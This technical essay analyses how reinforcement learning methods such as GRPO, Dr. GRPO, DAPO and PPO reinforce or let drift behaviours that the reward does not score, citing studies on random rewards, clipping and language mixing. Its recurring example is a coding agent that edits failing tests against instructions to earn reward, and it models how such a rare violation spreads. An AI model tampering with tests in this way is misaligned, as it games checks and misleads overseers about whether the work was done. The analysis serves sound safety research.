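In its last model, Geodesic replaced actions with patterns of internal cognition. One pattern mostly fails at the training task, while the other two, labeled aligned and misaligned, do equally well on it but behave differently on new tasks. The equations are the same as for two actions with equal reward, so whichever of these two patterns starts more common wins. Geodesic ran the model from three starting mixtures. The runs looked identical throughout training, but only the one that began with mostly aligned cognition behaved well on new tasks. Geodesic notes that the misaligned pattern might sometimes show in behavior during training and earn slightly less reward, in which case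 the aligned pattern could win even if it started less common.

### Does lock-in happen in language models?

Geodesic writes that the models, which have three actions and a single task, "definitely aren't proof that we'll see these same effects in LLMs". It also says that their exact dynamics depend on the softmax scores. This dependence matters because if each update instead multiplied an action's probability by a factor that depended only on its advantage, the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded actions would never change. Natural policy gradient methods approximate that update. Rollouts in a language model share parameters in complicated ways, so neither rule describes language model training exactly.

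There is some evidence that habits persist when they don't affect the reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how much reinforcement learning will change a behaviour by multiplying the behaviour's frequency after supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) by its average advantage. It reports that behaviours with an advantage near zero stay at their starting frequency. With one constant fitted on a single run, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains of individual reward components across 318 runs. Those components are all rewarded, so the correlation is weaker evidence about habits that the reward does not measure.

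This is consistent with lock-in. The Beam equation contains the same product of probability and advantage as Geodesic's, but the two count failures differently. If changelog edits are equally common among successes and failures, their average advantage is zero and the Beam equation predicts no change. In Geodesic's model, failure is a separate action from both kinds of fix, so both have above-average reward.

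On a real prompt, failed rollouts can also be compliant or violating. Suppose each of the four combinations of compliance and success has its own softmax score, and compliant and violating rollouts have the same success rate $s$. Then the log-odds of success rise at a rate of $2(1-p_v)\,s(1-s)$ for compliant rollouts and $2p_v\,s(1-s)$ for violating ones. With $p_v=0.25$, compliant rollouts improve three times as fast because the agent samples them three times as often. So $s_c$ rises above $s_v$, and complying, which at first made no difference to the reward, starts to increase it. If the agent violates the constraint 75% of the time, violating rollouts improve faster instead.

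In this four-outcome model, the majority habit, whether that is complying with the constraint or ignoring it, gains at first only if more than half of the rollouts succeed. Below that, the update mainly suppresses failures, and most failures also come from the majority habit. The safest conclusion is that nothing keeps a neutral habit in place, and that the majority habit tends to have an advantage if the model learns common routes faster than rare ones.

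### Random rewards

Random rewards are a useful test because they are indifferent to every habit at once. If a coin flip decides each rollout's reward, the advantage $A$ is independent of what the model wrote, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

Any single update still changes the model, because some rollouts in the group happened to succeed and others to fail. But these changes have no consistent direction, so the average change over many runs should be close to zero.

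Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested whether common algorithms follow the gradient by training Qwen2.5 Math 7B models on mathematics problems with random rewards. Performance stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, which approximates a natural policy gradient. It changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO made the model better with one random seed and worse with another. They then tried a much simpler problem, a choice between two options with equal average rewards. Training with plain REINFORCE produced no preference for either option, while GRPO shifted the policy toward the option it already favored at the start.

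*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments that show the same kind of drift, this time in a model's habit of reasoning in code. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and coin-flip rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Before training, the model used Python code in its reasoning for 65% of answers, although it couldn't run the code. With coin-flip rewards, that share rose to as much as 95.6%. Before training, answers with code were also more accurate than the rest (60.9% against 28.0%), so a shift toward code could raise accuracy even though the reward didn't depend on correctness.

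Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under the same treatment. Some never wrote code. One OLMo model wrote it 98% of the time but was less accurate when it did, so reinforcing a model's existing habit only helps if that habit makes its answers more accurate.

### How clipping can favor common behaviour

The *Spurious Rewards* team traced the drift to clipping, which comes into play only after the first gradient step on a batch, once a token's probability ratio $\rho$ has left the clipping interval. With random rewards, positive and negative advantages pull equally hard on average. The usual interval of 0.8 to 1.2 then has these effects:

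| Ratio $\rho$ | Pull from positive advantages | Pull from negative advantages | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.2 | removed | active | pushes the probability down |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | active | active | none |
| Below 0.8 | active | removed | pushes the probability up |

So the average gradient, which was zero without clipping, now pulls tokens back toward their old probabilities whenever they leave the interval. This affects high-probability and low-probability tokens differently because probabilities can't exceed 1. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed back down once it reaches 0.024, but one that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible. The team argues that high-probability tokens therefore have more room to grow, and that the model concentrates on what it already tends to do.

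The example shows that clipping treats the two tokens differently, but not how much this matters. Only tokens with a probability above about 0.83 are unaffected by the upper limit, and the rare token is also pushed upward if its probability drops below 0.016. The experiments give more direct evidence. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose during training, and so did the share of answers with code. The team then removed clipping, either by switching it off or by changing the batch sizes, in two different ways, so that each batch got only one gradient step. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise in code over 650 steps, though some unclipped runs with other seeds improved or declined by chance.

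Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the setup and disagreed. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and by their calculation the ordinary gradient term was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Runs without clipping often improved, while clipped runs could decline. In one unclipped run, a distilled Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150.

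The factor of 17 is not decisive. Under random rewards the ordinary term is noise, which accumulates with the square root of the number of steps, while a bias in a constant direction accumulates in proportion to the number of steps. A bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise at each step would equal it in total after about 300 steps. The unclipped runs that improved are stronger evidence, because they show that a gain doesn't require clipping.

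Chen and colleagues do agree that clipping changes behaviour. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Their analysis of a choice between two options gives one reason. For small updates without clipping, random rewards make the choice more varied on average if the more common option has a probability above about 82%, and less varied otherwise. If this carries over to compliance, an agent that obeys an instruction 95% of the time could slowly become less consistent under random rewards without clipping, while clipping would tend to keep it compliant.

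They explain the gains in accuracy differently, arguing that a stronger model has fewer wrong answers that random rewards can reinforce by accident. For a group of $G$ rollouts with $n_c$ correct, their measure of the damage from random rewards averages $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. This equals the total advantage that correct rollouts would receive under accurate rewards. On average, random rewards therefore remove the whole learning signal, which is smaller for a strong model. That may explain why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve.

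Another explanation, argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), is that training brought out MATH-500 answers the model had memorized. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. It concludes that the question is still open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still gives clipping as the explanation.

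The most informative reply so far came in autumn 2026. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two checkpoints of the same OLMo model, one from the end of its initial pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when it had started on more carefully chosen data. They trained both on exactly the same stored rollouts with exactly the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination:

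| Which checkpoint wrote the rollouts | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Memorized test answers can't be the full explanation, because the problems were synthetic. Rollout quality can't be either, because both checkpoints learned from the same rollouts. The effect of an update depends on the model, so a complete log of rollouts and rewards would not be enough to predict how far a neutral habit will move.

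Most of this argument is about why accuracy improves, but for unrewarded constraints the more important result is that a habit moved by about 30 percentage points under a reward that contained no information about it. Taking one gradient step per batch avoids the contribution from clipping, but not the random walk.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of an unscored property changing in a real training run is the language of a model's reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags. Neither part depended on the language or readability of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was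 hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. It also tested this reward on a smaller 7-billion-parameter model. Consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics performance was about the same with the reward, and coding performance fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people preferred the more readable output.

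The mixing may have been drift, or it may have helped the model succeed. The loss in coding is only weak evidence that it helped, because the extra reward could hurt performance a little even if mixing languages had no benefit. In a group where every answer is correct, that reward makes the update depend entirely on language, and in other groups it competes with correctness in determining the advantage. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) contrasts DeepSeek's result with a study of logic puzzles in which answers without mixing were more accurate.

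Simple lock-in does not explain the 7-billion-parameter run well. If that model began by reasoning mostly in the target language, lock-in should have made it more consistent, but it became less consistent. Lock-in fits better when the prompt is in a language the model knows less well and the model usually reasons in another. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) warns of this risk, arguing that methods like GRPO may amplify the imbalance between languages left by pretraining.

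Clipping is also an unlikely cause if the test used the settings of DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement learning stage. That stage set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so a token could become eleven times as likely before clipping had any effect, and there was effectively no limit on how far its probability could fall.

Another possible explanation is that the answers got longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write much longer reasoning, up to thousands of tokens per answer. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching language at each token, about 5% of 500-token answers contain a switch, but 63% of 10,000-token answers do, even though the model's preference hasn't changed. The same applies to any constraint that a single slip can break, such as the instruction not to touch the changelog. Longer rollouts are common in this kind of training because they often succeed more. Length alone is a weaker explanation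 for a falling share of target-language words, unless the model tends to stay in the other language once it has switched.

More recent developers plan for this loss. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that wrote in the correct native script 93.5% to 99.1% of the time in one evaluation before reinforcement learning began. Its developers warn that a convention missing from every reward "can disappear quickly even while benchmark reasoning improves". The second thoughts in Mellum 2's supposedly brief answers are a related case, but they look more like a behavior linked to success than drift, because hesitation may well help a model catch its mistakes. To check whether language mixing is also linked to success, a developer could compare mixed and unmixed rollouts within the same groups, and among answers of similar length. If the mixed ones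 succeed more often, the choice of language did make a difference to the reward.

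## The advantage of a rare violating success

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent not to edit the test files, and the bug is too hard for the agent to fix. Its honest attempts fail, but occasionally it edits the failing test and earns the reward. Breaking the constraint now raises the chance of reward, and GRPO gives the rare successful rollout a very large advantage. How much the agent's behaviour changes also depends on other factors, including what the other rollouts in the group did.

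### The gap between violating and compliant rollouts

Take a mixed group in which a share $q$ of the rollouts violate the constraint. Let $\hat s_v$ and $\hat s_c$ be the shares of its violating and compliant rollouts that succeed. The hats mark values counted in this one group, which can differ from the underlying rates $s_v$ and $s_c$. The group's mean reward is $\bar R=q\,\hat s_v+(1-q)\,\hat s_c$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. GRPO subtracts $\bar R$ from every reward and divides by $\sigma$, so the average advantages of the two kinds of rollout are

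$$\bar A_v=\frac{\hat s_v-\bar R}{\sigma},\qquad \bar A_c=\frac{\hat s_c-\bar R}{\sigma}.$$

Subtracting one from the other removes the mean:

$$\bar A_v-\bar A_c=\frac{\hat s_v-\hat s_c}{\sigma}.$$

Violating rollouts have a higher average advantage than compliant ones whenever they succeed at a higher rate, and a small $\sigma$ widens the gap. Multiplying the gap by $q(1-q)$ gives the group's covariance between reward and violation, divided by $\sigma$.

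The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the violating rollouts' mean advantage $\bar A_v$ is $(1-q)$ times the gap between the two means, and the compliant rollouts' mean advantage $\bar A_c$ is $-q$ times the gap. A lone violation among 16 rollouts therefore has an advantage of $15/16$ of the gap, while the compliant rollouts average $-1/16$ of it.

### Four groups of sixteen

Each of these groups contains one violating rollout and 15 compliant ones.

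| What happened | Mean reward | $\sigma$ | Advantage of the violation | Average advantage of compliant rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the violation succeeded | 0.0625 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| The violation and 8 compliant rollouts succeeded | 0.5625 | 0.496 | +0.88 | −0.06 |
| All 16 succeeded | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the violation failed | 0.9375 | 0.242 | −3.87 | +0.26 |

When only the violation succeeds, its advantage is $(1-0.0625)/0.242\approx3.87$. The update raises the probability of the rollout that edited the tests and slightly lowers the probability of each of the 15 failed rollouts that did not.

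When eight compliant rollouts also succeed, each gets the same +0.88 as the violation. The compliant average is slightly negative because the seven failures get −1.13 each. The violation is above that average on the basis of a single rollout, which is weak evidence that violating helps. Had that rollout failed, its advantage would have been −1. If violations succeed about half the time on this prompt, these positive and negative advantages nearly cancel over many groups.

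If every rollout in a group succeeds, the reward has no effect on compliance, even if the violating rollout took an obvious shortcut. If only the violating rollout fails, perhaps because the agent broke the test file while editing it, training strengthens compliance even though compliance itself earns no reward. Such groups may not be unusual. In the Qwen Team's review of software-repair rollouts, more than half of those that tampered with tests failed.

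A lone success can have an advantage of 3.87 without its group producing a large overall update. By the formula from Bay and Yearick, the step is $\sigma$ times the contrast between successes and failures, so the multiplier is 0.242 for a group with one success and 0.5 for an evenly split group. But the lone success receives all the upward weight in its group, while in the evenly split group eight successes share it. Each of those eight gets a weight of 0.0625, about a quarter of what the lone success gets.

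The size of the group caps the advantage. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that with exact statistics a success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. This grows without limit as successes get rarer. In a real group of $G$ attempts, $p$ is the observed share of successes, which is at least $1/G$ if any attempt succeeded. A lone success therefore gets $\sqrt{G-1}$, as Li and colleagues note in their work on Sudoku. That is 2.65 in a group of eight, 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64. For a given group size, a lone violating success gets the same advantage whether such successes occur once in a hundred attempts or once in a million.

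### The same groups with other baselines

Several common methods keep the group but change what GRPO does with $\sigma$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by $\sigma$, on the grounds that dividing gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Leave-one-out, or RLOO, compares each rollout with the average of the others. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps GRPO's formula but discards groups with uniform rewards and samples replacements.

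The table gives the violation's advantage, with the compliant average in brackets. The batch-wide figures assume the batch contains equal numbers of these four groups.

| Method | Only the violation succeeded | The violation and 8 others succeeded | All succeeded | Only the violation failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +3.87 (−0.26) | +0.88 (−0.06) | 0 | −3.87 (+0.26) |
| Mean only (Dr. GRPO) | +0.94 (−0.06) | +0.44 (−0.03) | 0 | −0.94 (+0.06) |
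| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | +1.00 (−0.07) | +0.47 (−0.03) | 0 | −1.00 (+0.07) |
| Batch-wide division | +3.11 (−0.21) | +1.45 (−0.10) | 0 | −3.11 (+0.21) |
| Discarding uniform groups (DAPO) | +3.87 (−0.26) | +0.88 (−0.06) | replaced | −3.87 (+0.26) |

None of these choices changes the sign of the advantage, so every method reinforces violations that earn more reward than the rest of the group and discourages those that earn less. Comparing raw sizes down a column would be misleading, because a trainer could offset a constant factor by changing the learning rate, so the ratios along a row are more informative. With GRPO and DAPO, the violation's advantage is 4.4 times as large when it succeeds alone as when eight others succeed too, compared with 2.1 times for the other three methods. Dividing by the group's own $\sigma$ thus shifts training toward prompts where violations are almost the only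 successes, and equally toward prompts where they are almost the only failures.

DAPO's filter also raises the weight of every group with mixed rewards, because it replaces groups whose rewards are uniform. On the problem set that Bay and Yearick analyzed, 32% of groups of 16 would have uniform rewards, so the weight of each remaining group would rise by about half. The increase is larger when successes are scarce. If no compliant rollout can succeed on any training prompt, 1% of rollouts violate the constraint and half of those violations succeed, then about one group in 13 contains a success. Plain GRPO would average that group with 12 that contribute no gradient, while DAPO would fill the batch with groups that contain a success. Each update toward violation would then be about 13 times as large, but would require sampling 13 times as many rollouts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) observes that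 with an ordinary mix of prompts, the filter mostly drops the very hard ones and leaves a batch of medium difficulty.

A learned value function, as in PPO, predicts the baseline instead of computing it from the group's rewards. If the network predicts a 6% chance of success on the hard bug, the lone violating success gets an advantage of about +0.94 and each failure about −0.06, as with Dr. GRPO. But if all 16 rollouts succeed on a prompt where the network predicted 90%, each gets +0.10, including the violating one, so a group with uniform rewards still produces an update.

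The network can also make a new prediction at each token. The usual estimate, in the form that *DAPO* gives, is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_t)$ is the predicted future reward before token $t$, $R_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are settings between 0 and 1. Suppose the network predicts 5% until the agent edits the test and 90% afterwards, and treat the edit as one token. With both settings at 1, the edit and everything before it get +0.95, while everything after it gets +0.10. With $\lambda=0$, the edit gets +0.85 and most other tokens get almost nothing. A good value function can thus reinforce the violation itself far more precisely than GRPO does. For a rare violation this advantage should be small at first, since the network has seen few examples from which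 to learn that the edit matters.

Comparisons of these methods have mostly measured accuracy, and their results differ on how much the division matters. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found batch-wide division more robust than division within the group. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, compared division within the group, division within a minibatch and no division, and found no significant difference in final performance or in how quickly answers grew longer. Hu and colleagues trained on only 30 competition problems from 2024 and tested on the 2025 competition. GRPO reached 95% on the training problems and 0% on the new ones, while their method reached 71% and 2.5%. This fits the idea that group-level division speeds up the learning of whatever happens to work on particular prompts, but 30 problems is an unusually small training set.

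### Small differences in fractional rewards

Dividing by $\sigma$ has its strangest effect when rewards are fractions, such as the share of tests passed. GRPO's advantages depend on the relative sizes of the reward differences within a group, not their absolute sizes. Suppose 15 compliant rollouts each pass 19 of 20 tests and a rollout that edits a test file passes all 20. The violating rollout's reward is only 0.05 higher than the others', but $\sigma$ is also 20 times smaller than when rewards were 0 and 1, so its advantage is again +3.87. With Dr. GRPO it would be about +0.05.

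Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) call this low-variance amplification in *MDP-GRPO*. They trained models on prompts with up to six checkable instructions, such as words to avoid or a required ending, and rewarded the fraction of instructions that each answer followed. Answers to the same prompt often scored nearly the same, so GRPO turned tiny differences into large advantages. They also note that subtracting the mean discards the absolute level of reward, so a group of good answers and a group of bad ones can get identical advantages. *CoRPO* (2025) describes how GRPO with graded rewards can also reinforce a failed rollout. For example, an agent that tampers with tests and still fails the task will get a positive advantage if the rest of the group did worse.

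Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues' remedy mixes the GRPO advantage with a second advantage measured from a fixed point, and passes both through a function that limits their size. This would shrink the +3.87 advantage. With a single pass-or-fail check, the fixed-point advantage is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. When all 16 rollouts in a group succeed, standard GRPO gives each of them zero advantage, but this method would reinforce them all, whether or not they complied. On a small Llama model, it improved strict compliance by up to 5.0% over standard GRPO. The instructions in that experiment were part of the reward, so the result is little evidence about instructions that the reward leaves out.

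In *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that groups with nearly uniform rewards are especially common when models reason about images, because a model can get an answer wrong by misperceiving the image as well as by reasoning badly. They calculate the standard deviation of rewards over prompts of similar difficulty instead of over one prompt.

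### Every token shares the credit

GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to all its tokens. Suppose the lone violating success is 2,000 tokens long and the command that edits the test takes up 40 of them. All 2,000 tokens get an advantage of +3.87, including the 98% used for reading files, reasoning about the bug and writing a closing message.

Comparison with the rest of the group removes some of this. If all 16 rollouts start with the same sentence, each of its tokens gets +3.87 once and −0.26 fifteen times, which adds up to zero. The net push begins where the rollouts diverge. But a single group can't separate the edit from everything else peculiar to that rollout, such as an odd variable name or an unusual order of steps. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) argues formally that when successes are few, the part of the update that comes from them is noisy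 because it rests on very few samples, often just one. If the agent succeeds by editing tests in many groups, the edit recurs while the incidental details vary.

Rollout length also affects how strongly a violation is reinforced. The original GRPO objective divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that this favors short successes and penalizes long failures less per token. If editing the test takes 500 tokens and a real fix takes 2,000, and both succeed, the two rollouts get the same advantage, but each token of the violation gets four times the weight. Shortcuts are often short, so this can favor violation even when both routes always succeed, as long as another rollout in the group fails. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length, while DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same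 weight.

Although the credit is spread evenly, the resulting change is concentrated in a small share of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, at each token of solutions to competition problems. After training with DAPO, the next-token probabilities had hardly changed at more than 83% of positions. In a second model, trained with GRPO and tighter limits, the figure was over 98%. When the team let the original model write the solutions but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. The reverse substitution eliminated the gains from training.

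At the positions that changed most, training mainly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible. Such a shift can determine whether the model obeys a constraint, because obeying it can depend on one decision, such as which file to open for editing. An update can change that decision and leave the surrounding text almost unchanged.

However, these measurements reveal little about very rare decisions, because the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which mainly reflects where most of the probability lies. If the chance of starting an edit to a test file rose tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, the divergence would be about 0.0002, far below the 0.1 that the team used to separate small changes from large ones. A developer who saw no change at 98% of positions could still have missed a tenfold increase in violations.

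### What clipping does to unlikely tokens

If the trainer takes several gradient steps on each batch, clipping limits how far a large advantage can raise a token's probability. Clipping can bias training even under random rewards, but when a violation is rewarded, the upper limit mainly restricts increases for unlikely tokens, since a very likely token can't become 1.2 times as probable. In the runs that *DAPO* reports, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

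Clipping stops the objective from directly raising a rare token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value, whether the token's advantage is +3.87 or +0.88. The larger advantage only gets the token there in fewer steps. With one gradient step per batch, clipping does nothing and the size of the advantage has its full effect.

Clipping applies to each token separately, so the limit on a whole violation can be looser than the limit on each token. If the agent must make three unlikely choices in a row to edit a test, and each becomes 1.2 times as likely, the sequence becomes about 1.7 times as likely. If the violation depends on one unlikely choice and everything after it was already nearly certain, the limit stays close to 1.2.

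*DAPO* raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 to give unlikely tokens more room to grow, because its models were losing variety early in training and some groups consisted of almost identical answers. In the paper's step-by-step comparison, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 36% to 38% with this change. The Qwen Pilot Team found that the higher limit led to changes at more positions, including positions where the original model had been confident. If a model is confident that it should leave the tests alone, the higher limit would therefore also give a rewarded violation more room to grow, though none of these experiments measured violations.

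### Falling diversity

Later updates can reinforce a violation only if the model keeps producing it, and reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group produces an update without containing a particular rare kind of success. If a share $\mu$ of all rollouts succeed, including a share $\tau$ that succeed in the rare way, the probability for a group of $G$ is

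$$(1-\tau)^G-(\mu-\tau)^G-(1-\mu)^G.$$

Suppose half of the rollouts succeed and 1% are violating successes. The formula then gives the chance that a group has mixed rewards but no violating success: 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. Very small groups often have uniform rewards, which provide no training signal, while very large groups usually include a violating success. Groups of the size that developers commonly use tend to reinforce the common successes without including a violating one.

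When a group of rollouts contains no violating success, the violation can become rarer even though nothing penalized it. The probabilities of all rollouts must add up to 1, and Plyusov and colleagues show that successes missing from a group can lose probability even while the total success rate rises. In their simulation of 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct, the initially correct actions kept most of their probability when groups were very small or very large but lost much of it at intermediate sizes. They caution that the group sizes at which this happened don't carry over to language models.

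Language models show the same tendency. Researchers usually measure it with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. When $k$ is large, pass@$k$ depends on rare successes. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that training steadily raised the success rate of single attempts at mathematics problems, but pass@256 fell below that of the original model after about 300 steps and kept falling. They attribute this partly to interference, in which learning to solve some problems made the model less likely to produce its earlier correct solutions to others.

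This narrowing can help or hurt an unrewarded constraint. If most successes comply with the constraint, a violating success that turns up once in a few hundred attempts tends to disappear. If the model can succeed only by violating the constraint, training concentrates on the violation, and the compliant attempts disappear instead. A compliant solution that works once in a few hundred attempts could be lost in the same way.

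### Does GRPO neglect rare successes or amplify them?

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) argue in *Rewarding the Unlikely* that training can neglect rare successes. They trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, using groups of 32 proofs per theorem. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked each group's proofs by their probability under the original model and checked which correct ones had become more likely by the end of training. Training usually raised the probability of the correct proofs that were already most probable, but almost never that of the least probable. They call this rank bias and argue that it doesn't come from the GRPO objective, which gives equally correct proofs the same advantage. They suspect it comes from the way the optimizer works.

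Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add a statistical argument in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, which considers only groups that contain both successes and failures. On a hard prompt, the average reward in such groups is higher than the prompt's true success rate, so successes get too little credit. This happens in every such group if the true rate is below $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. For example, if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a success should have an advantage of 9.95 after division by the true standard deviation, but it can get at most 3.87 in a group of 16.

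The evidence for amplification is at least as direct. Mroueh proves that, under a simplified version of GRPO with a KL penalty, the success rate on a prompt converges to a value above the reference policy's, as long as the initial rate is above zero. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable success rate. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter to 99%, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. Prime Intellect's experiment with the word "Tuesday" shows that a rare rewarded habit can also become common in a real language model.

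The disagreement is partly about what to compare GRPO with. An advantage of 3.87 is too small compared with Yang and colleagues' baseline, an ideal method that knows the true success rate, but large compared with Bay and Yearick's, which leaves out the division. Yang and colleagues also note that, without the division, the error averages to zero once the silent groups are included. Underestimating a rare success in this sense makes learning slower than it could be, but the update still favors the success.

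The more important difference is whether anything else in the group succeeds. Mroueh's analysis, like Bay and Yearick's, treats all successes on a prompt as one outcome. In Mroueh's solution, each update multiplies the reference probability of every successful rollout by the same factor. Violations that make up 1% of successes therefore stay at 1% of successes, but if violations are the only successes on a prompt, amplifying success amplifies violation. He et al. studied competition among successes. Even before training, their model could solve 7,707 of the 9,600 training theorems within 32 attempts, so many groups probably contained several correct proofs.

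A simple model treats the four combinations of compliance and success as actions with softmax scores, each with a probability equal to its share of the group. If a violating rollout is the only success, one GRPO update raises the log-probability of violating success 9.4 times as much as when eight compliant rollouts also succeed, although the advantage is only 4.4 times as large. When there are no compliant successes, probability leaving the failures can go only to violating success. When there are eight, most of it goes to compliant success, whose log-probability rises nine times as much as that of violating success. Violating success still becomes slightly more common, but it makes up a smaller share of successes.

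He and colleagues also measured the probability of exact proofs, whereas many different rollouts can comply with or violate the same constraint. An agent can edit the same test with thousands of different commands and explanations, so one particular rollout may become less likely while the probability of editing the test rises. A rollout's probability also shrinks with its length, so the lowest-ranked proofs may often have been the longest. Rank bias is therefore weaker evidence about $p_v$ than it first appears.

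GRPO probably amplifies a rare violation when compliant rollouts on the same prompts nearly always fail, and tends not to amplify it when they often succeed. A direct test would vary the success rate of compliant rollouts while keeping the violation's starting frequency and reward fixed.

Methods that reinforce rare successes more strongly could change this balance. He et al. found that taking two or three passes over each batch reduces rank bias, because common successes reach the clipping limit first and later steps then act on the rare ones, although clipping still limits how far an unlikely token's probability can rise. Their other remedy reduces the reward for the most probable correct proofs by up to about a quarter and leaves the reward for the least probable almost unchanged. If the rare success is a violation, the agent receives more reward for it than for an ordinary compliant success.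 *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) directly increases the advantage of rare correct answers, which would have a similar effect on prompts where those answers are violations.

Plyusov and colleagues instead multiply all of a group's advantages by $(1-k/G)^\gamma$, where $k$ is the number of successes, $G$ is the group size, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With eight rollouts per prompt, this raised a Qwen model's average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. With $\gamma=1$ and groups of 16, the advantage of a violation that succeeds alone falls only from 3.87 to 3.63. But when 15 compliant rollouts succeed and only the violation fails, its advantage shrinks from −3.87 to −0.24, which removes most of the push toward compliance.

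## How a first violation spreads through training

Suppose the coding agent has edited a failing test once and earned the reward. The resulting update barely changes its behaviour, but the next batch comes from the updated model, so it contains slightly more test edits, each of which can earn the reward again. Over hundreds of steps, this loop can turn a one-in-a-thousand violation into the agent's usual behaviour. The same training also teaches the agent to fix bugs honestly, and the better it gets at that, the less it gains by editing tests. Whether the violation spreads depends mostly on which behaviour the agent learns faster.

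### The feedback loop

Assume that each update changes the violation probability in proportion to the covariance between reward and violation. With $\kappa$ for the speed of learning,

$$\frac{dp_v}{dt}=\kappa\,p_v(1-p_v)(s_v-s_c),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_v}{1-p_v}=\kappa\,(s_v-s_c).$$

If the gap in success rates stays constant, the odds of a violation grow exponentially. With $\kappa=0.1$ per step and a gap of 0.8, a violation rate that starts at 0.1% reaches 1% after 29 steps, 10% after 59 and 50% after 86. During the first 29 steps, a developer who read 50 rollouts would probably see no violations.

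This is the replicator equation, which evolutionary game theory uses for competing strategies. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* notes that natural gradient ascent on softmax scores gives exactly this equation, while ordinary gradient ascent gives a closely related one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the replicator form for GRPO with a KL term and a slower form for GRPO without one. The slower form matches Geodesic's model, where a hack that starts at 0.1% takes about ten times as long to take over as one that starts at 1%. In the replicator form, a rare violation grows at a rate proportional to $p_v$ rather than $p_v^2$, so the 0.1% hack takes only about 1.5 times as long.

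Prime Intellect's experiment with forest stories is a rough test. The company rewarded several words in separate runs, and "Tuesday" was the rarest of them.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
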